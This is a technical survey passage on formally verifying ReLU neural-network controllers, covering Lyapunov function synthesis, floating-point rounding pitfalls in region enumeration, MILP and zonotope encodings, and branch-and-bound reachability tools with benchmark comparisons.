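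A new neuron can also change V in regions that were already fine, as they acknowledge. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, respond to this by writing V as a difference of two maxima:

V(x) = max(0, α1ᵀx, α2ᵀx, …) − max(β1ᵀx, β2ᵀx, …).

V is zero at the origin. It is positive elsewhere if, for every nonzero x, at least one αᵀx is positive, and each β is a weighted sum of the α's with non-negative weights that total less than 1. With one state, for example, |x| − x/2 has this form. The search then has to satisfy only the decrease condition. To make V more flexible, the program adds a term to one of the maxima, which changes V only where the new term is the largest in that maximum.

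Yarbrough and colleagues allow V to have several hidden layers and use the plant's exact nonlinear equations. Their program, Hyperlyve, lists the regions of V and checks V's sign at every corner except the origin. Many of V's boundaries pass through the origin, which violates the general-position assumption of most enumeration programs, so they designed Hyperlyve to work without that assumption.

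Within a region, the gradient g of V is constant, and the decrease condition becomes g·f(x) < 0, where f(x) now stands for the rate of change of the state. This expression is usually not affine, so checking corners is not enough. Hyperlyve instead computes bounds on it and splits the region until the bounds settle the question. One of their examples is

ẋ1 = −x1 + x1·x2, ẋ2 = −x2,

which is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. An early candidate with eight neurons had 16 regions, and ten of them contained violations. Each violation becomes new training data for the next candidate.

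They report proofs for systems that current general-purpose verifiers cannot handle. They also show that checking a piecewise-affine V is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can rule out violations in polynomial time in every case. Their theory assumes continuously differentiable dynamics. A loop with a ReLU controller usually has kinks, so applying the method there would also require splitting V's regions along the controller's boundaries.

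### Alternating between a learner and a verifier

Chen and colleagues avoid listing the regions. They consider a discrete-time PWA plant with a ReLU controller and alternate between two programs. The first, the learner, works with a finite set of sample states. Each sample x gives the inequality

f(x)ᵀ P f(x) ≤ xᵀ P x,

which is linear in P. The learner chooses a P near the centre of the set that these inequalities allow, so that any new inequality that rules out this P removes a large part of the set.

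The verifier then solves a mixed-integer quadratic program, with one 0-or-1 variable per neuron and one per plant mode, to find the state where V rises the most. If V falls even in that state, the proof is complete. Otherwise the state becomes a new sample. If no matrices remain for the learner to try, no quadratic Lyapunov function exists for that region of interest. When the set of valid matrices contains a ball of radius ε, the number of rounds needed to find one grows at most in proportion to n³/ε², where n is the number of states.

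They also use a piecewise-quadratic V that needs only one matrix and is quadratic in the current and next states together. Because the next state is a piecewise-affine function of the current state x, V has as many pieces as the closed loop. For a system with two state variables, the matrix has only ten independent entries.

Both test controllers are networks trained to imitate an MPC law. One has 30 hidden neurons and controls an unstable double integrator, and the other has 40 and controls a pendulum that can touch an elastic wall. The third column gives the width of the largest region of interest for which the stability proof worked, as a fraction of the width of a reference region. For the double integrator, the reference is the MPC law's region of attraction.

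| System | Form of V | Region of interest | Rounds | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Double integrator | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51.4 |
| Pendulum and wall | quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Pendulum and wall | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124.2 |

The piecewise-quadratic functions gave larger proved regions of attraction, but took five to twelve times as long. The proved regions are smaller than the regions of interest because each is the largest level set that fits inside. To certify all of the MPC law's region of attraction for the double integrator, Chen and colleagues had to change the controller so that, at each step, a small optimisation replaces the network's output with the nearest permitted input that keeps the next state in the region.

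The verifier leaves out a small box around the origin, where a single linear law applies. For the double integrator, the box extends 0.0172 in each direction, and the eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix there have magnitude 0.54. The absolute values of the entries in the matrix's two rows add up to 0.53 and 0.86. Both sums are below 1, so each step maps the box into itself, and a trajectory that enters it stays and converges. The verifier's last worst case lay on the edge of this box, where V was about 0.00006 and fell by only 0.0000007. Without the exclusion, the smallest decrease would have been zero.

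A follow-up, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020), extends the approach to other models that mix continuous states with discrete modes. A later section covers Schwan, Jones and Kuhn's mixed-integer method, along with other techniques for very large networks.

Such proofs have since become a test for general network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a small ReLU network models the dynamics of a two-dimensional quadrotor. The verifier must certify the stability conditions on randomly chosen rings, c1 < V(x) < c2. Certifying one ring does not prove the conditions for states outside it, so a complete stability proof would need rings that cover the whole region of interest, plus an argument for the states near the equilibrium.

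### Using the Lyapunov function of an MPC law

If a network imitates a stabilising MPC law, Fabiani and Goulart can prove stability with the Lyapunov function that law already has, which is the optimal cost MPC computes at each state. They don't need to list regions or search for a new V. The proof relies on two quantities that their MILPs, described earlier, compute. These are the largest size of the network's error e(x) and the Lipschitz constant of that error, which bounds how fast it can change.

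The middle piece of the three-mode example shows why both numbers matter. With an error in the control input, the next state is x/2 + e(x). If the error never exceeds 0.01, then

|x(k+1)| ≤ |x(k)|/2 + 0.01,

and the state settles within 0.02 of the origin, but it need not reach it. Suppose the error is also zero at the origin and has a Lipschitz constant L below 1/2. Then |x(k+1)| ≤ (1/2 + L)·|x(k)|, and the state converges to zero.

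The general theorem has the same two stages, each with its own threshold. In the first stage, trajectories start in the largest level set of the MPC cost within the permitted states and converge to a smaller level set. The second stage covers the states from which the MPC law's linear feedback near the origin can run without meeting any constraint. The proof is complete if these states include the whole smaller level set. The proof assumes that the MPC law makes the origin exponentially stable and that the MPC optimisation problem always has a solution along the trajectory.

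Fabiani and Goulart's later paper on uncertain plants gives an explicit formula for the threshold on the error's size. The original controller there has a piecewise-affine Lyapunov function Ψ that shrinks by a factor λ < 1 at each step. An error of size ē adds at most τ·ē, where the constant τ depends on the plant and on Ψ:

Ψ(next state) ≤ λ·Ψ(x) + τ·ē.

For any slower rate ρ between λ and 1, Ψ still shrinks by at least the factor ρ wherever Ψ(x) ≥ b, provided ē is at most (ρ − λ)·b/τ. With λ = 0.8, ρ = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the largest permitted error is 0.005/τ. A ρ closer to 1 allows a larger error but guarantees only slower convergence.

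## Is the conversion still exact in floating-point arithmetic?

The conversion is exact in real arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of most operations. The tree and the network can therefore assign a state to different regions when it lies very close to a boundary. Rounding can also make a conversion program miss a region or list one that does not exist. The resulting errors in the control input are usually tiny, but a proof that relies on exact equality no longer applies to the program that runs.

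### How a tree and its network can disagree

Take a network with one input whose first hidden neuron outputs h = ReLU(0.1·x). A second-layer neuron has the weighted sum s = 10·h − 3, so it should switch at x = 3. In double precision, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits, the forward pass at x = 3 runs as follows:

1. The product 0.1·3 rounds to 0.30000000000000004, because 0.1 has no exact binary form.
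2. Multiplying by 10 gives 3.0000000000000004.
3. Subtracting 3 leaves about 4.4 × 10^−16, which is positive, so the neuron is on.

A conversion program multiplies the weights first. The product 10·0.1 rounds to exactly 1, so the tree tests whether x − 3 is positive. At x = 3 the difference is zero, so the tree takes the "off" branch.

In this example, such disagreements occur only for inputs within about 10^−15 of the boundary. If the output is continuous, they barely change it, because the laws on the two sides nearly agree there. A controller that chooses among actions, however, can return a different action, and the two trajectories may then diverge. Monke and colleagues therefore report that their RENTT trees match the network only up to machine precision.

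Even inside a region, the deployed network is not exactly affine. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth, and the image classifier's output fluctuated irregularly although every neuron stayed in the same state. The pattern of errors also differed between implementations of the same network because they carry out the arithmetic differently.

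### Boundaries that meet or coincide

Conversion programs are most likely to fail when boundaries lie in special positions, known as degenerate ones. For example, three lines through one point divide the plane into six sectors. At the common corner, Berzins's corner-and-edge method replaces the zero recorded for each neuron with a plus or a minus, which gives eight sign patterns, two of which belong to no region.

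Berzins assumes that such positions do not occur, citing a theorem that almost every ReLU network lacks them, and leaves the exceptions to future work. But engineers sometimes create the exceptions on purpose. For example, García Soto and Prabhakar set all biases to zero to make the origin an equilibrium, so every first-layer boundary passes through the origin.

Even without degeneracy, the computed corners are slightly inaccurate. Berzins checked the weighted sums that should be zero at each corner and found errors of at most about a ten-millionth of the domain's width. Berzins calls this check necessary but not sufficient, and it does not measure how far the computed corners are from their exact positions.

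Boundaries can also coincide. Suppose two first-layer neurons have the weighted sums x1 and 2·x1. Both switch along the line x1 = 0, so only the regions where both neurons are on or both are off have an interior. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) describes a march in which neighbouring regions differ in exactly one bit. Flipping one neuron from the right half-plane could give the inequalities x1 ≥ 0 and 2·x1 ≤ 0, which hold only on the line itself, so the march would never reach the left half-plane.

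The rule by Vincent and Schwager handles this case, since it flips every neuron whose boundary coincides with the shared facet. But a program must check whether two rows of rounded numbers describe the same hyperplane. If it tests for exact equality, a difference in the last digit makes it flip only one neuron. With a large tolerance, it may treat two close boundaries as one and skip the region between them.

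Duplicate inequalities also cause errors in the redundancy test. If a program tests each of two identical inequalities against the full list, both look redundant, and dropping both removes the facet they define. Vincent and Schwager therefore delete duplicates before testing. They also start the march from a point inside a region, because the pattern at a boundary point may describe a region without an interior.

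### Five regions or eight?

The number of regions can also depend on how a program treats weighted sums that are exactly zero. For example, García Soto and Prabhakar list eight regions instead of five for their controller with four neurons and no biases.

Their definition of a partition requires regions that do not overlap. Their splitting procedure, however, uses closed half-spaces for both parts, so ties belong to both. With this rule, each of the 16 conceivable patterns contains at least one point. The following table compares it with the rule that a neuron is on only if its sum is positive:

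| First-layer neurons that are on | Closed: with interior | Closed: half-lines | Closed: single points | "On" only if positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| first only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| second only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| none | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The surplus comes from the row for no active neurons. Both hidden outputs are zero throughout that row's sector, so the weighted sums of both output neurons are zero too. Each sum satisfies both "at least zero" and "at most zero", so the program lists the same sector four times, each time with the law u = 0.

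The published list also has eight entries, but only three of them share a law, so it cannot be this list. Under a different tie rule, where a neuron counts as on when its sum is zero or positive, there are six patterns, one of which covers only a half-line.

The copies do not change the controller's output, but they multiply a verifier's work. Over ten steps, eight regions allow about 1.07 billion conceivable sequences, compared with 9.8 million for five. Larger layers make this worse. If a whole layer is off and the next layer has 20 neurons without biases, closed half-spaces can produce 2^20 copies of one region, or about a million. Nonzero biases prevent this because each neuron's weighted sum then equals its bias, which is either positive or negative.

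Copies also give one facet several neighbours. The sector where only the second hidden neuron is on shares a facet with the all-off sector, so a march that crosses this facet could enter any of four identical regions. Distinct activation regions never share only part of a facet. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that the polyhedra of two activation patterns always meet in a common face, where the sums of all neurons that differ between the patterns are zero.

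Merging can destroy this property. The controller u = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)) returns zero wherever x1 ≤ 0, so an engineer can merge the two regions on that side into one half-plane. Two regions with different laws border this half-plane, one with u = x1 below the x1 axis and one with u = 0 above it. A march over the merged list that looks for only one neighbour per facet would miss one of them.

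### How tolerances lose and invent regions

LP solvers usually work in floating point and accept a solution that violates the inequalities by less than some tolerance, such as 10^−6. Consider

u = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 1.00000001).

This network has three regions, and the middle one is 10^−8 wide. No input leaves the first neuron off and turns the second on, because x would have to be at most 1 and greater than 1.00000001. But x = 1 violates the second condition by only 10^−8, so the solver accepts it and the program lists a region that does not exist.

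To avoid this, a program can require each region to contain a ball of some minimum radius, as Hyperlyve does. A minimum of 10^−6 removes the invented region, but it also removes the real one in the middle.

How much the program then loses depends on the algorithm. Layer-by-layer splitting treats the thin region as part of its right-hand neighbour, which changes the output by at most 10^−8. A march that starts at x = 0 and does not search past discarded regions stops at x = 1 and misses everything to the right. With more input variables, the march can often get around a thin region, but not around a strip that crosses the whole domain.

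A thin region can matter even when no other region lies behind it. If the outgoing weights in this example were 10^8 and −10^8 instead of 1 and −1, the output would rise from 0 to 1 within the middle region, and a verifier that ignored the region would get the wrong output for states inside it. A spurious region is less dangerous because it only adds a case to check and perhaps a false alarm.

### Proofs that fail for the deployed network

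Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can invalidate real verification results. They used a verifier that encodes a ReLU network as an MILP and should therefore give exact answers. They darkened images until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the label. Then they took the worst permitted change the verifier found and added random perturbations of about 10^−7.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations of each network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the deployed network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. The number of failures ranged from 1 to 25 out of 32, depending on the dataset and the implementation. The most vulnerable implementation used a fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors.

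These images were deliberately placed close to the limit of what the verifier could prove, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary inputs. CROWN, a verifier that uses approximate bounds, could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digit images. Its approximations left a wider margin for error, which prevented wrong answers here.

Jia and Rinard then built a network for which CROWN also gives a wrong result. In exact arithmetic, all neurons before the last hidden one are always on within the domain they chose, and the last is always off. Its bias is as large as that condition allows, so its weighted sum reaches zero but never exceeds it. Converting this network would give a single region where that neuron outputs zero. But in all five implementations, rounding errors made the neuron's output positive for some inputs, by enough to change the classification. Like a conversion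 program, CROWN multiplies the weights of always-active layers together in advance, so its rounding differs from the deployed network's.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used much larger errors. In double precision, 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 equals 1, but 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 equals 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition. They built a network with a neuron that computes this sum. The network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The solver inside the verifier may add in another order and get 0, which makes it look as if the neuron never switches on. This fooled the verifier with all three solvers and all the settings they tested.

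Zombori and colleagues also used the neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network shifted its answer to the next digit. The permitted changes to an image included brightening this pixel, so the true error rate was 100%. The verifier reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network. Large weights are easy to notice, but the team could hide each one by spreading it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary weights.

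Higher precision in the verifier would not solve the general problem. If the deployed program adds in the harmful order and gets 0, a verifier with perfect arithmetic would calculate 1 and analyse behaviour that never occurs. So a proof about the deployed program has to account for its number format and the order of its operations. That order can change from run to run on parallel hardware.

A network trained for control is unlikely to contain weights like these by accident. Zombori and colleagues found that changing every weight of the original classifier by up to a billionth of its size left the test accuracy unchanged. The same changes exposed the hidden switch about half the time and otherwise usually disabled it. For an ordinary controller, the more realistic risks are ties, thin regions and properties that hold only by a tiny margin.

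### Exact fractions and certificates

Every floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so a program can turn the stored weights into fractions and calculate the regions without rounding. García Soto and Prabhakar use the Parma Polyhedra Library, which handles whole numbers of any length. Their eight regions still include duplicates, which come from the tie rule. The result is exact only for the numbers given to the library. The double-precision value of 0.7, for example, differs from 7/10 by about 4 × 10^−17.

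In exact arithmetic, the numbers need more bits with every layer. A single-precision weight has 24 significant bits. An ACAS Xu network has seven weight matrices, so one product of weights along a path can need 168 bits, and each entry of K is a sum of many such products. Jia and Rinard expected exact solvers to be too slow for large networks. They also pointed out that the solvers' results would hold only for a network implementation that computes exactly, and they knew of no deep learning library that offers one.

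Gokavarapu's approach is cheaper. An ordinary solver does the search in floating point, and a small program checks its conclusions with fractions. To show that a region A x ≤ b is empty, the solver supplies non-negative multipliers y with

yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist for every empty region. For the invented region above, the inequalities are x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1.00000001. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.00000001, which is false, so the region does not exist. A single point, such as x = 1.000000005, proves that the thin region does exist.

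An empty region in a d-dimensional input space always has a certificate of emptiness with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so a certificate needs at most six of the 300 inequalities. A layer-by-layer conversion would need a certificate each time it does not split a region, so the 39,835 regions reported earlier would require at most about 12 million certificates.

These certificates cannot refute strict inequalities directly. The conditions x ≤ 0 and x > 0 contradict each other, but if x > 0 is relaxed to x ≥ 0, both conditions hold at x = 0. Gokavarapu either adds a small margin to the strict inequality or supplies multipliers that prove the opposite inequality. The paper's examples are small enough to check by hand, so they do not show how long this would take for a full controller.

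### Tie rules and margins

If a neuron is on only when its sum is positive, each state belongs to exactly one region. This fixed tie rule adds little work, but the program has to store which faces belong to each polyhedron, and many tools do not support that. Vincent and Schwager use closed polyhedra instead, which does not change the output. For García Soto and Prabhakar's controller, discarding the closed regions that have no interior and deleting duplicates also gives the correct five regions.

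A controller that chooses among actions needs more protection, because rounding can change which action it picks at a tie, whatever the tie rule. A verifier can enlarge every region by slightly more than the possible rounding error and check both actions where regions overlap. The proof then covers whichever action the deployed program takes.

Other proofs can still hold despite rounding errors if they have enough margin. The three-mode example maps [−5, 5] into [−4, 4], so [−5, 5] stays invariant if the total error in the next state is at most 1. In García Soto and Prabhakar's closed loop, each step reduces the state's distance from the origin to at most 82% of its previous value. If rounding adds an error of at most ε per step, the state settles within about 5.6·ε of the origin.

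The slack has to exceed a proven bound on the error. For a sum of n products, a standard bound is approximately

n · r · (|w1·h1| + … + |wn·hn|),

where r is 6 × 10^−8 in single precision and 1.1 × 10^−16 in double precision. It holds for any order of the additions. With 33 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 2 × 10^−4 in single precision and 4 × 10^−13 in double. The later layers then multiply this error by their own weights. For the neuron with weights of 10^17, the bound is about 66, far more than the true value of 1, so the bound would expose the trick.

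Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a margin, for example by proving a property for changes up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999. The verifier's own errors could be larger than that margin. They suggest directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This is faster than exact arithmetic, but the analysis must match the deployed implementation, and changing the algorithm or number format can invalidate it.

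Another option is to restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the rounding errors, the program can remove those errors completely by rounding each result to the nearest permitted value. But if it also rounds each layer's output to a coarser grid, the controller becomes a step function instead of the original PWA function, and the verifier has to model its jumps.

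An engineer can also check the deployed code, including every rounding operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. Without an added model of the mathematical library, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but reported 121 violations that do not exist, and PeSCo wrongly declared ten tasks safe.

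### Deploying the tree that was verified

If the engineer deploys the verified tree instead of the network, differences between the two no longer affect the proof. The verifier must treat the tree's stored coefficients as exact, because these rounded values define the controller.

Running the tree still introduces rounding error, but much less. Each test, and each output of the final affine map, adds up only one product per input and a constant. With two inputs, the bound above therefore has three terms, and no error passes through further layers. A small margin around each test is then enough to cover the rounding.

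A tree is also safer than a list of regions. If a program rounds the inequalities of two neighbouring regions separately, a narrow gap can open between them, and a linear scan may find no region for a state in the gap. In a tree, both sides of a boundary use the same test, so every state reaches a leaf. Rounding may still create a small jump between the affine laws at the boundary, which the proof must allow for.

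However, the tree usually uses more memory than the network. It must also include every branch that a state can reach, and a RENTT tree built from training samples may omit some of them.

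## What is done when there are too many regions to list?

A verifier can leave the network as it is and examine individual regions only where the proof depends on them. For example, one controller that steers a unicycle, a simple model of a car, has four inputs and one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs. The formula S(500, 4) allows up to 2.6 billion regions. If all of them occurred, listing them at the speed Hyperlyve reached on the Rejoin network would take more than four days. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports a 79-second proof for this controller that every trajectory from a small box of starting states reaches the target within 50 steps.

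The proof is much shorter than the list because trajectories from a small box pass through only a small part of the state space. One calculation can also cover many regions at once when a property holds by a wide enough margin.

### One yes-or-no variable per neuron

A mixed-integer linear program can describe the network exactly without listing any regions. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum s lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive. Its output h = ReLU(s) satisfies

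h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ s − L·(1 − z), h ≤ U·z,

where z is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. This is the encoding that Serra and colleagues used for counting, with separate bounds in place of one large constant. Neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the domain need no variable.

The solver first lets z take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then allow every point in a triangle with the upper edge

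h ≤ U·(s − L)/(U − L).

For L = −1 and U = 3, the true output at s = 1 is 1, while the triangle allows any value from 1 to 1.5. If the property holds for all the values allowed, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the solver repeats the calculation with one variable fixed at 0 and then at 1. Tighter bounds L and U shrink the triangle, so the solver can rule out cases earlier.

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses this encoding to certify networks that imitate MPC. The paper's formula for a single neuron is correct, but its formula for a whole network swaps L and U. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons controls a power converter with two states. The network imitates a robust form of MPC that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the control input. The solver found a largest error of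 0.073, so the network keeps the state within its limits and brings it into a small set around the target, where a linear control law can take over to complete the convergence.

Schwan and colleagues also have a method for ordinary MPC, which lacks this built-in tolerance. They use the MPC problem's optimal cost J as the Lyapunov function and search for the state where

J(next state) − J(x) ≤ −ε·‖x‖²

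comes closest to failing. Each value of J comes from an optimisation problem of its own. They replace the problem for the next state with its optimality conditions, using one more 0-or-1 variable for each inequality constraint. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program.

This direct check can succeed where Fabiani and Goulart's conditions on the network's error fail. On a double integrator, those conditions prove convergence to the origin itself only if the error near the origin is below 0.0010, and none of the networks Schwan and colleagues trained had an error that low. The direct check proved convergence even for some very small networks, but it failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons. Schwan and colleagues attribute these failures to chance in training.

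The solving time grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. It does not depend directly on the number of states, which largely determines the number of regions. Schwan and colleagues consider the solving times manageable. For comparison, they cite a statistical method that took about 500 hours to establish stability with 99% probability on a problem of similar size.

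### Hybrid zonotopes

A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map. A hybrid zonotope adds variables that can only be −1 or 1, together with linear equations that link all the variables. It can therefore describe a union of many polytopes in one formula.

For a ReLU with inputs between −α and β, the graph consists of two line segments. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, describe both segments at once. Written out, their formula is

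h = β·(1 − p)/2 and s = h − α·(q + t)/2, with p + p′ = 1 + t and q + q′ = 1 − t.

Here t is −1 or 1, and p, p′, q and q′ lie between −1 and 1. If t = 1, the first equation gives p = 1, so h = 0, and s can take any value from −α to 0. If t = −1, the second equation gives q = 1, so s = h, and this shared value can be anything from 0 to β.

Joining these descriptions layer by layer gives the graph of the whole network, which is the set of all pairs (x, N(x)). Each neuron adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations, so the description grows in proportion to the number of neurons. An earlier version by two of the same researchers grew exponentially.

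*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes propagating sets backwards through a network as a known difficulty. With the graph in this form, a backward step only adds the condition that A x + B u lies in the target set. An explicit list would produce a separate piece for every region that leads to that set.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two linear plants, each with a controller that has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and a clipped output:

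| Plant | States | Backward steps | Two-valued variables | Building the sets (s) | Proving safety (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 5 | 85 | 0.045 | 0.64 |
| Ground robot | 4 | 5 | 95 | 0.012 | 0.75 |

For the double integrator, two methods based on linear programming took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds to build their sets. Both sets were too large and wrongly suggested that the system might be unsafe.

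The short building times are slightly misleading, because the hard part is querying the set after it is built. The double integrator's set may be a union of as many as 2^85 polytopes, and testing whether it contains a starting state requires solving an MILP. Hybrid zonotopes make it convenient to carry an exact set from step to step, but they do not remove the combinatorial problem.

### Branch and bound with linear bounds

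Branch and bound uses the same idea as an MILP solver but replaces the linear programs with bounds that take much less time to compute. We can illustrate it with the four-region controller from the first section,

u = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

with both states between −1 and 1. Both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2. On this interval, ReLU(s) is at least s/2 and at most s/2 + 1. Using the upper bound for the first neuron and the lower bound for the second gives

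u ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − (x1 − x2)/2 = x2 + 1.

Swapping the two bounds gives u ≥ x2 − 1. This proves that the controller differs from the linear law u = x2 by at most 1. We needed a four-leaf decision structure to get the same result earlier, but this calculation uses no regions.

Now suppose we want to prove that u ≤ x1 + 1. The lower bound for the second neuron can be any line a·s with a between 0 and 1, and a = 0 works best here. It gives u − x1 ≤ (x2 − x1)/2 + 1, which can be as large as 2, so the test is inconclusive. The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron:

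- If it is on, u − x1 = x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most x2 and therefore at most 1.
- If it is off, u − x1 = −x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most −x1 and therefore at most 1.

The proof needs two cases instead of four because the second neuron's state does not matter. In the worst case, the verifier has to fix every neuron, and each remaining case is a single activation region. Branch and bound therefore saves time only when many branches can stop early.

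A verifier can split the input box instead of a neuron. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and accounts for the conditions from earlier splits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) attributes much of the tool's speed to graphics processors, which can bound many cases in parallel.

### Enclosing the reachable set

Enclosing the reachable set in a box or a convex hull reduces computation, but errors accumulate if a program starts each step from the previous step's enclosure.

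In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) avoid this by computing the reachable set at every time step from the starting box. They chain copies of the closed loop into one network, choose a set of directions, and use branch and bound to find how far the state can move in each. These bounds define a polytope around the reachable set. The directions change over time to match the shape of the set.

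A test of the method used a linear quadrotor model with six states and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. By the estimate N^d / d!, the network has about 95 million regions over its whole input space. The method took 214 seconds to enclose the reachable sets for 12 steps. Another method, which divides the starting box into a uniform grid, did not finish in 27 hours. A version with a greedy division took 19 seconds, but it bounded each set in 12 directions, compared with about 35 on average for the adaptive polytopes. The starting box was tiny, with positions varying by at most 0.1 and velocities by 0.0002.

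Polynomial zonotopes can also represent curved, non-convex sets. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) replaces each uncertain ReLU with a parabola and an error bound. For sums between −1 and 1, the parabola is (s + 1)²/4, and the ReLU is never above it and at most 0.25 below it. The narrowest band between two parallel straight lines that contains the ReLU over this range is 0.5 wide.

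The polynomials also keep the connection between each state and its control input, which the explicit form keeps exactly. On a version of the unicycle task, this method took 3 seconds, while two earlier tools took 93 and 526 seconds.

### The largest closed loops

Akinwande and colleagues apply branch and bound to the whole closed loop, including nonlinear plants. Their program, CLIPPER, puts linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear terms and passes these bounds through all time steps together with the network. It can split on a neuron or on the value of a state variable at an intermediate step. Splitting this way made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting box into the same number of cases.

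Six tools were compared on 12 tasks from a 2025 competition. The table gives times in seconds for tools including OvertPoly, which solves mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), and CORA, which contains the method by Kochdumper and colleagues.

| Task | States | Steps | Hidden neurons | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 12 | 60 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 300 | 0.7 | 562 | 2.0 |
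| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 500 | 79 | 3,941 | 13 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 192 (sigmoid) | 3.5 | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 128 | 865 | unsupported | 265 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 128 | 106 | unsupported | 7.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 220 | 15 (sets only) | too large | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 192 (sigmoid) | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |

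The 15 seconds for the airplane controller were spent computing the sets, not proving anything, since the controller violates its specification. No tool in this comparison proved a property of a system with 12 states. The largest successful proofs involved six states or 500 neurons. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also puts the limit for such methods at hundreds of neurons. All the proofs are for discrete-time approximations of the original plants.

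The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one had adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. CLIPPER verified that controller eight times faster than the other, and CORA verified it 36 times faster. With these methods, a controller's training can therefore affect verification time as much as its size does.

### What an explicit list offers in return

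Implicit methods are usually faster for answering a single question about a network. Kochdumper and colleagues collected competition results for five combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. Vincent and Schwager's marching program verified two of them, in 34 and 41 seconds, and failed on the other three. α,β-CROWN verified all five in 0.35 to 1.4 seconds each.

Enumeration has become much faster since then. Hyperlyve listed all the regions of an ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds, about as long as α,β-CROWN took for 11 questions at its average speed. The computers differed, and checking a property on the list also takes time, so 11 is only a rough estimate of the number of questions at which listing starts to save time. But an engineer can compute the list once and reuse it for every later property, as long as the network stays the same.

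The list also supports analyses that need the individual pieces, such as a search for a Lyapunov function with a different formula in each region. It is easier to audit too, because an inspector can check one region's inequalities, law and proof without repeating the whole search. A complete audit must also confirm that the regions cover the domain.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) provides some indirect support for explicit forms. It notes that closed-loop analysis scales much better when a controller is defined on a finite partition of its inputs, because the verifier does not have to bound neuron activations. The paper tests controllers that are Boolean circuits, which an engineer can repair locally where the analysis fails. These circuits were not converted from ReLU networks, so the result does not show that converting an existing network would save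 time.

Schwan and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, their method scales worse than computing the explicit MPC law, because its computation time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons as well as the number of constraints. In practice, computing the explicit law can take longer for some problems. In the four larger cases that Fabiani and Goulart tested, the MILPs finished within an hour, but computing the explicit law did not.

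### Listing only the regions that matter

An engineer can also combine the two approaches by listing only the regions that the closed loop reaches. Kochdumper and colleagues describe exact methods that do this by carrying a set of states through the network and splitting it only at neurons whose weighted sum takes both signs on that set. The number of sets can still grow quickly over time unless the program merges them, which makes the resulting set larger than the exact one.

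Another option is to list only the regions near the equilibrium. Bounds on the weighted sums show in advance how long the list can get. Suppose only eight of the unicycle controller's 500 neurons can switch inside a small box. The box then contains at most S(8, 4) = 163 regions, even if the other 492 neurons switch elsewhere. The engineer can use this list to prove stability near the equilibrium, and use branch and bound to show that trajectories from further away enter the box.

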